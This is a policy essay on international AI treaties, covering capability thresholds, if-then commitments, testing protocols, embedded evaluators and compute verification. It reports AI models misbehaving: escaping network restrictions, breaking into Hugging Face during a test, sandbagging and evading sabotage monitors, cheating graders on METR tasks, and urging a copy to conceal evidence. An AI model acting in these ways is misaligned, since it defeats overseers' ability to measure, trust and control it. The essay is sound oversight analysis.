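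Critics reply that most of the examples don't set a clear threshold. Models gradually get better at the skills they would need to copy themselves, so it isn't obvious when they would cross the line. Current models arguably already "facilitate" weapons development to some degree, as a good chemistry textbook does. Two governments could sign the same ban with very different ideas of what it prohibits.

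Supporters accept that there are grey areas, but say a technical body could define each line and update it. They also point out that any safety limit is somewhat arbitrary. The nuclear regulator could have chosen 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and reactors would still be safer than with no limit. Some company thresholds are already fairly exact. One of OpenAI's is reached when an AI system lets the company make an advance comparable to the one between two of its 2024 models in a fifth of the time, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate mitigations.

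The supporters are right that governments can agree on a principle before defining its terms, as they did in nuclear treaties. But without a definition, one government has very little basis for holding another to a ban. The wording drafted above could define help with weapons. "Greatly improve itself" would need a similar definition before anyone could enforce a ban on it.

### Whether any number is premature

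Some researchers think it is too early to write any figure into an agreement. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds governments had adopted were short-sighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. Scholefield and colleagues report her point that "scaling laws", which link a model's compute to its performance, are patterns in past data and not laws of nature. Capability tests are not much more reliable. The British government's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, and small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably.

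The treaty proposals also support this view, since their thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of 1,000 or more. An official figure might also do harm by reassuring people about every model below it. Once companies have planned around a number, they will resist changing it.

But governments cannot wait for a precise figure if dangerous models may be developed before one is available. A threshold without a figure leaves each company to decide for itself what counts as "significant".

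A threshold that triggers a ban needs to be more precise than one that triggers testing. If a ban begins at a level ten times too low, it stops much harmless research, and if it begins ten times too high, it may allow the model it was supposed to prevent. The same error in a testing threshold does much less harm, because it usually leads to some unnecessary tests or a few missed models that other measures might catch. The EU and California already use thresholds that differ tenfold, and the largest developers work under both.

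## Deciding what must happen when a threshold is crossed

Two governments can agree on what a threshold means and still want different things to happen when a model reaches it. One might want a phone call, while the other wants training to halt. If they wait until then to decide on the response, the government whose company built the model will have the most to lose and the most influence over the decision. An agreement therefore has to specify in advance the required response, the evidence that triggers it, and who judges that evidence.

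### Agreeing on a response before agreeing on the danger

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay it until certain mitigations are in place. In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to make sure that a determined user could not extract this advice, and that terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the model's weights. If it couldn't do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

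People who disagree about how soon such a model will appear can accept the same commitment. Those who expect it soon get protection, while those who doubt it will ever come expect to pay for little more than testing. The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the probability that the capability appears, H the harm that the mitigations would then prevent, C their cost and T the cost of testing. The expected gain from signing is

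p(H − C) − T.

Suppose H is $100 billion, C is $10 billion and T is $0.1 billion. A government that puts p at 50% expects to gain $44.9 billion by signing, and one that puts it at 1% still expects to gain $0.8 billion. But a government that thinks the mitigations would prevent only $5 billion of harm expects to lose by signing, whatever probability it uses. If-then commitments can therefore settle a dispute about how likely a danger is, but they are much less useful when governments disagree about how bad it would be.

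The argument depends on five premises:

1. The parties agree that the capability would justify the response.
2. They can tell when a model has the capability or is close to it.
3. Effective mitigations exist, or developers will wait until they do.
4. False alarms are rare enough that doubters really do pay little.
5. The parties will keep the commitment once the condition is met.

Biological weapons fit the first premise best, because nearly every state has already renounced them. Cyberattacks fit it less well, because a government may want its intelligence service to have a model that can break into foreign networks.

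On the second premise, Karnofsky concedes that the ideal experiment, in which amateurs try to build and release a real weapon with a model's help, is impractical. Testers have to use easier tasks, and the results can understate a model's ability if testers prompt it poorly or overstate it if the model has memorised similar questions. He suggests leaving a buffer, so that the duty starts when a model seems near the capability.

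The third premise was doubtful when he wrote. Users could get round almost any model's refusals with prompts called "jailbreaks", and he saw no guarantee that anyone would solve this by a given date. A promise to wait for adequate mitigations might then mean an indefinite pause, which makes C far larger than a doubter probably assumed.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Companies made these promises about models that did not yet exist, when the sacrifices involved seemed remote. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI is revising its framework now that its models are approaching or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision may well improve the rules, but an agreement between states should at least stop one party from changing the required response by itself once a model is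 close to a threshold.

### Six possible duties

Drafters can choose from a range of duties, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Duty | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Notify other states | Some secrets may leak, and officials may ignore the next notice | Other governments may learn of the danger from the first attack |
| Convene them | A technical doubt may become a diplomatic quarrel | Each state reacts alone and may blame another for an attack |
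| Admit outside testers | Staff lose some weeks, and more people have a chance to steal secrets | Nobody corrects the developer's mistake |
| Apply set mitigations | Legitimate users face refusals and delays, and monitoring uses up computing power | Users get dangerous help, or the model does damage by itself |
| Restrict release | The developer loses sales, and people defending networks lose a useful tool | Harm can spread wherever people have access, and nobody can recall published weights |
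| Halt training | Chips stand idle, rivals catch up, and safety research may stop too | The developer builds a more dangerous model, which thieves could steal or which could escape control |

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of these burdens. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that closer monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company's mitigations may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. According to a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* on the Chinese technology site IT Home, OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September.

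How much evidence a duty should require depends on the two costs. Let F be the cost of carrying out the duty needlessly and M the harm it would prevent if the model really is dangerous. If p is now the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the duty is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

If a needless notice costs $1 million and a necessary one prevents $1 billion of harm, governments should send it once the probability that it is necessary reaches about 0.1%. If a needless three-month halt costs $5 billion and a necessary one prevents $50 billion of harm, the required probability is about 9%. Nobody can estimate these sums well, but the difference shows why one treaty should attach different duties to different levels of evidence. For the same reason, a duty to restrict release can apply on fairly weak evidence, at least when a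 developer plans to publish its model's weights, which cannot be undone.

Cheap duties can still start too early. If officials receive a notice about every new model, they will soon stop reading them.

### Duties that start before there is proof

A treaty duty could take effect either when testers prove that a model has crossed the threshold or when they cannot rule it out. If the tests are inconclusive, the duty applies only under the second rule.

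Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it completes a certain cyberattack in at least 10% of attempts, and testers run 40 attempts. With a standard 95% confidence interval, they can rule out a rate of 10% only if the model never succeeds, and can prove a higher rate only if it succeeds at least nine times. One to eight successes would therefore trigger a duty that applies when testers cannot rule out a crossing, but not a duty that requires proof of one.

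The rules also give developers different incentives to test. If a developer runs five attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 52%. A rule that requires proof that the model has crossed the threshold lets the developer stop there and release it, while a "cannot rule out" rule makes the developer pay for more testing until it has enough evidence to clear the model.

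Many existing tests could never satisfy a rule that requires proof of a crossed threshold, because their designers made them easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but answering them well does not show that it could. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that some tests can rule out a crossing but not establish one, and says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

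One biology test shows how much the choice matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, on which OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a warning. The model scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions, and a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The test therefore could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, even though the 63% score would not support a finding that it had.

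Taken literally, however, "cannot rule out" would cover every model, since no finite number of tests can exclude a rare success. The treaty would have to name the tests, the number of attempts and the confidence level. A test also stops distinguishing between models once every new one passes it, and a duty based on it then applies to everyone. OpenAI thinks this test may be too easy for current models and is considering dropping it.

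For most of the duties in the table, the better rule is that they apply when a crossing cannot be ruled out. Halting all training is expensive enough that it should require more, such as stronger evidence of a crossing or evidence that the developer's mitigations have failed.

### Who declares a crossing

The developer is usually the first to know that a threshold has been crossed, but it also pays for the response. Suppose a delay would cost it $1 billion if needless and would prevent $50 billion of harm if necessary. By the formula above, the delay is worthwhile for the world as a whole once the probability that it is necessary reaches about 2%. If the developer would bear only a twentieth of the harm, $2.5 billion, the delay is in its own interest only once that probability reaches about 29%. Concern for its reputation and its staff's consciences may lower that figure, while a close race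 with a competitor raises it.

Developers' judgements of themselves are also hard to contest. A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI rejected the accusation (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). In August the two leading American developers reached different conclusions about their own most capable models. OpenAI slowed down, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the mitigations in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both may have been right, since their models and mitigations differ, but each company made the decision itself.

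A government can demand test results and may have classified knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons, but it also has reasons to delay declaring that a threshold has been crossed. A declaration could hurt a company that the government regards as a national asset, reveal to rivals what the company's models can do, or restrict a model that the armed forces want. The government might also be too quick to declare a crossing when it dislikes the company. In August, the United States was still working out how to review models before release, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that companies did not yet know how long a review would take or who would get access to the models.

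An international body would have less at stake commercially, but it would depend on governments for money and on developers for information. If its member states had to vote on each finding, a government could protect its own company by lobbying the others or asking for more studies. No such body for AI exists yet.

A developer, its government and the international body each have reasons to delay, so an agreement should let any one of them trigger the lighter duties of notification and outside testing. Lifting the heavier duties would need the body's consent. A result above a fixed score on an agreed test could also start the duties without anyone having to declare a crossing. Similarly, under the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, sanctions returned unless the Security Council acted to stop them.

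### What OpenAI did with Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has "specified" mitigations that would meet a Critical standard. Another part of the framework requires the mitigations to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, so specifying them is not enough for development to resume. That part also extends extra precautions to models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them,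 and a board committee oversees the process, but no one outside the company has to approve the decisions.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

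The pause was partial. On 18 August OpenAI said that some Astra training and testing already met the new rules, but a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. It also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later linked that pause to a separate event in July, when agents running on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The most disruptive pause may therefore have resulted more from an accident than from a crossed threshold.

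OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On a newer set of 20 flaws, it had found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system.

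The same announcement said that Astra's mitigations were good enough for release. The model had refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and other filters backed up those refusals. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reported that when told to, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes evade the monitors meant to catch sabotage.

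OpenAI seems to have followed its framework and been unusually open about an uncertain result. It expanded its precautions before it had proof and held the model back for nearly four weeks. But the company chose the tests, judged the results, wrote the standard for resuming and decided that it had met it. It had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced a revision on 18 August, but the declaration two weeks later still used the 2025 definition.

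### Three draft clauses applied to Astra

Suppose the United States had been party to a treaty with the same cyber threshold and these clauses:

> If a developer cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold, its government must inform the other parties within 72 hours and send them the test results. The parties must meet within 14 days of that 72-hour deadline. Nobody may release the model outside the developer, except to approved testers, until an independent panel has accepted the mitigations. The panel must decide within 60 days of the same deadline.

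The table compares this version with one in which the duties start only when the developer declares that the model has crossed the threshold.

| Duty | Starting from "cannot rule out" on 7 August | Starting from the declaration on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | By 10 August | By 4 September, the day after release |
| Convene | By 24 August | By 18 September, 15 days after release |
| Approve | No release from 7 August; decision by 9 October | No release from 1 September; decision by 3 November |

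The notice would have made little difference to the timing, since OpenAI had already told the public. But the August announcement contained no test results, which other governments could have used to warn hospitals, banks and software makers. The clause would matter more for a secretive developer. An incident channel like the one the United States and China announced in September could carry the notice.

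A meeting on 24 August would have come four days before OpenAI restarted its largest run and ten days before the release. The other parties could have asked for joint tests or questioned the plan to restart, but they could not have ordered anything, because the clause only obliges the parties to meet.

The approval clause would have had the largest effect. Unless the panel finished early, the release on 3 September would have put the United States in breach, and OpenAI might have had to wait another 36 days. The panel could have used that time to examine whether monitoring is an adequate safeguard for a model that sometimes evades it. The delay would have cost OpenAI sales and kept a useful tool from people who fix software flaws. The panel could have reduced both harms by approving ordinary uses first and advanced cyber work later, much as OpenAI did.

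Drafters would also have to decide what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a developer can gain by sending its data late. Counting it as refusal would let a government block a foreign competitor by having its experts on the panel keep asking questions. The agreement could pause the countdown whenever the developer owes the panel information, and count a missed deadline as approval.

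The rule would work much worse if it took effect only when the developer declared a crossing. Other governments would hear about the model after customers had it. The ban on release would formally apply from 1 September, but OpenAI chose that date itself. A developer could release a model before declaring a crossing, or keep saying only that it could not rule one out.

Even the stricter version has a serious gap, because none of the clauses covers training or use inside the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so a ban on release would not have prevented the attack. A fourth clause could turn OpenAI's own rule of 7 August into a legal duty by requiring developers to suspend any internal work that does not meet specified security standards and to let outsiders check the work that continues.

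The parties would also need a rule for dangerous models released by developers in countries outside the treaty. OpenAI allows itself to lower its mitigations if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. When it does so, it must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, must say publicly what it is doing, and must remain more protective than the competitor. A treaty could keep those conditions and let the panel decide whether a developer meets them.

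### A model that stays below the higher threshold

Anthropic's results for chemical and biological weapons test the clauses differently. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. It also said that, without mitigations, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

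If the treaty used the lower threshold, all three duties would apply, and the panel would have to approve the mitigations before release. If it used only the higher one, Anthropic's finding would trigger no notice, meeting or review, and other governments could not tell whether the model had fallen far short of the threshold or almost crossed it. Anthropic had also rewritten the higher threshold that spring. Whether or not the change affected the result, a treaty would need its own wording so that a company could not change the threshold shortly before testing a model against it.

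Requiring developers to report near misses would help. Astra's biology results show how this could work. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having reached its lower threshold, High, but concluded that it had not reached Critical because it fell short on all four tests for that level. One of them asks a model to predict which altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528 on it, which is 88% of the warning level of 0.600. If the treaty had required a notice at 80% of the warning level, other governments would have received the result without any restriction on the release.

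They would also have learned that OpenAI set the warning level with advice from internal and external experts and calls it preliminary. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 on the same test, so it would have triggered a notice as well. A notice imposes little burden, so a measure this rough is enough to trigger one, but a ban on release would need a better measure.

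## Checking whether a threshold has been crossed

A government that wants to know whether others are keeping an AI agreement needs to find out whether any model a developer has declared can do more than the agreement allows, and whether anybody is training a model without declaring it. Testers check declared models by setting them tasks, while inspectors look for undeclared training by tracking chips, buildings and electricity. Success at one job doesn't help much with the other, because testers can't examine a model that nobody has handed over, and even a complete count of chips won't reveal how much a model knows about nerve agents.

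### Drawing out a model's full ability

A capability threshold applies to the most a model can do, but a test shows only what it did under one set of conditions. Evaluators therefore try to bring out abilities that ordinary use might not show, a process they call elicitation.

Evaluators usually ask the developer for a version of the model without its trained refusals. They use a program called a harness to connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a computer where it can run code. The harness gives the model its task, carries out its commands, returns the results and controls what it keeps in memory during a long job. Evaluators may give the model more time, let it try again many times or train it briefly on similar tasks. They also read its reasoning to find out whether it failed because the task was too hard or a tool was broken. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party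 evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which would miss much of what a model can do with tools and time.

The number of attempts testers allow can change a model's score. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Which figure matters depends on the danger. The 65% is the better guide for hacking, because a hacker can see which attempt got into the network. A novice following ten different recipes for a pathogen may not know which one is right, so the 10% is the better guide there.

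Even a careful test's results may not apply outside it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation.

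### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

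METR could not settle on a value for h because the estimate depended on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
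|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is very wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

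Suppose a treaty restricted models with a time horizon above 24 hours. The American government could cite 11.3 hours and correctly say that it had used the tester's standard method. A rival could cite 71 or 270 hours from the same page and accuse the United States of a breach. American and Soviet officials argued for years over how to read seismic signals from tests near 150 kilotons, even though a bomb's yield, unlike a model's time horizon, has a single true value.

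A rule that imposes duties whenever testers cannot rule out a crossing would settle this case, because 24 hours lies within both intervals and below the third estimate. With a limit of 50 hours, the answer would still depend on the method, because testers could rule out a crossing if they used METR's standard method but not if they discarded the attempts.

Counting cheating as failure also gives a developer near the threshold a reason not to reduce its model's cheating, since each caught attempt lowers the measured ability. METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Closing the loophole and running the task again would be better. For a cyberattack threshold, testers should probably count some of the cheating as success, since extracting hidden code is the kind of skill they are looking for.

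### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day

A model's test result can depend as much on the software around it, called a harness, as on how the test is scored. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

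If a treaty set its limit at 80%, Astra would be well below it with the standard harness and well above it with the better software. A government defending the release could reasonably say that only the standard harness treats all companies alike, and the foundation itself uses that score for comparisons. But the treaty's limit is meant to restrict dangerous ability, not compare companies. If customers or thieves could use the better software, or write something like it, the higher score is closer to the risk.

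A model's measured ability can rise after its release without any further training. If somebody publishes a better harness, a model that tested below a threshold in March might test above it in June.

### What a testing protocol must fix in advance

Neither time horizons nor puzzle scores measure help with weapons, but tests of such help involve the same choices. The parties have to make them before they know whose model will benefit. An annex on testing would need to cover at least the following points:

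1. Testers examine the exact model that the developer intends to use or release, and a version of it without refusals.
2. They run every test with a shared harness and with the best one available, including the developer's own, and apply the threshold to the higher score.
3. The annex fixes the number of attempts, the time and the computing budget.
4. If the model cheats, testers repair the task and repeat it. Until they have done so, they cannot treat the task as evidence that the model is below the threshold.
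5. A second team can rerun the tests from complete logs.
6. Clearance lapses after a set period, or earlier if better software or further training raises the model's ability.

The parties should publish this procedure but keep the questions secret, because a developer could train a model on questions it has seen. They also need a rule for deciding when a test has become too easy to be useful. METR's experience suggests that they will also need some expert judgement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI. Under a treaty, a panel could make such a judgement, but it should have to give its reasons, and notification and outside testing should continue in the meantime.

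No protocol fully deals with a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and had considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI reported that a copy of the model had tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed this, but said it would worry more if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators need access to the developer's training records and internal monitoring, because tests just before release are not enough to distinguish an honest model from one that is skilled at deception.

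### Who should do the testing

| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, from the start of training | Very little, because it pays for a bad result | Its secrets stay inside, but it may lack classified knowledge about weapons |
| Auditor embedded in the company | Whatever the contract allows, at most about that of an employee | Depends on who selects and pays it, and who approves its reports | Confidentiality agreements and redactions; the auditor may also work for rivals |
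| National institute | What the company offers or the law compels | Independent of the company, but not of its country's interests | Can hold classified information, which it may not share abroad |
| International body | What states agree to give it | Potentially the greatest, though members may put pressure on it | Hardest to assure, because its staff come from rival countries |

Developers know their models best, but outside reviewers can catch mistakes in their reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought had too few respondents, asked overly coarse questions, and was a weak guide to the overall risk. For an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR had access to internal documents,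 written answers and interviews with key staff that ordinary users of the model could not get.

The conditions attached to this access can weaken the result. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and said it had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight. Payment is less of a problem here because METR takes no money for evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

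National institutes have begun to compare their methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the EU. American, British and Singaporean experts had already led a joint test of one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Such work is good preparation for a treaty, but the network cannot require anyone to provide a model for testing, and China was not a founding member.

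An international body would need to test a model without learning how to copy it, and the company would need to run the tests without seeing questions that might contain weapons secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. If the method works with rival states, Chinese experts could put secret questions to an American model without obtaining its weights, and American experts could do the same with a Chinese model.

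The most practical arrangement for now is for the home country's institute to run the agreed tests and for another party's institute to repeat a sample of them on the same model. Embedded auditors could supply the training records. The developer would still do most of the testing, but its results would no longer determine whether a threshold had been crossed.

### What the companies' September pledges have produced

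On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Both companies have since signed agreements, but the terms differ considerably.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Faculty, the consulting firm's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

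The agreement with METR is stronger. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover.

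Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR staff on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the team's work. Anthropic withholds its model designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it says it will generally try to share them when the need is great enough. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator.

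OpenAI's four agreements, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must approve the staff they talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Less than METR had proposed; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
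| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying assessors can see some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Outside testers normally get much less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team will work on site and report to both OpenAI and the public.

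Critics do not think this amounts to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that standards for embedded evaluation don't exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

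The rules on publication are also restrictive. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

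Inspectors may be as short of time as they are of access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. The team had so much material that it had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or left out key details. An international inspectorate with similar time would face the same difficulty.

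Almost none of this work directly checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold for weapons. OpenAI's pilots cover model behaviour and the quality of its safeguards, and thezvi notes that none of them examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, comes closest with its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. But SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, at which evaluators need the company's approval to publish.

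### Checking for undeclared training

All these evaluators can test only the models they are given. To find out whether a country is secretly training others, inspectors have to look at computing power.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would need to establish that declared models came from the training the developer describes and have the properties it claims. They would also need to establish that known data centres have no computing time left over for secret work, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper considers only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months.

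States would start by declaring their data centres, chips and large training runs. Inspectors could check the declared number of chips against production records, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. An international register could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. If a factory refused to take part, governments could cut off its supply of equipment.

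Next, inspectors would visit the declared sites. They could count chips, install cameras and measure electricity use and the data passing between chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. Over 90 days, the site can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the declared work adds up to 2.5 × 10²⁵, the operator has to explain the other 6 × 10²⁴. But if the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 10%, the operator could leave about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations undeclared without inspectors having clear proof. That is three times the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether, so enforcing a low limit would require very accurate measurements.

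Inspectors can also repeat part of the declared work. A developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they reach the next saved copy. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and inspectors rerun n of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

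1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the intervals a developer reports for a training run are false, rerunning 60 chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one false interval. If only 0.5% are false, the chance falls to 26%. Shorter intervals take less computing time to rerun. For a training run of 10²⁶ calculations split into 1,000 equal intervals, 60 reruns would keep a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s busy for almost six months. Splitting the same run into 10,000 intervals cuts this to about 17 days.

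The method has weaknesses. Two runs can differ slightly even when nobody cheats, because chips round numbers in a different order, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance. Baker and colleagues also list a need for ways to detect code and data designed to fool the rerun. A successful rerun doesn't show that a site did nothing else, so inspectors would need the electricity measurements too.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that read traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, but that developers or states could probably evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial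 progress. Many of the devices do not exist yet, but whistleblower programmes could begin much sooner.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. A government that selects loyal staff will lower both figures.

### Hidden sites are the weakest point

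Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the legal limit falls, because a small data centre looks like many other buildings. Monitoring a known chip does not get much harder under a lower limit, and covert factories for advanced chips would still be larger than the data centres inspectors had to find.

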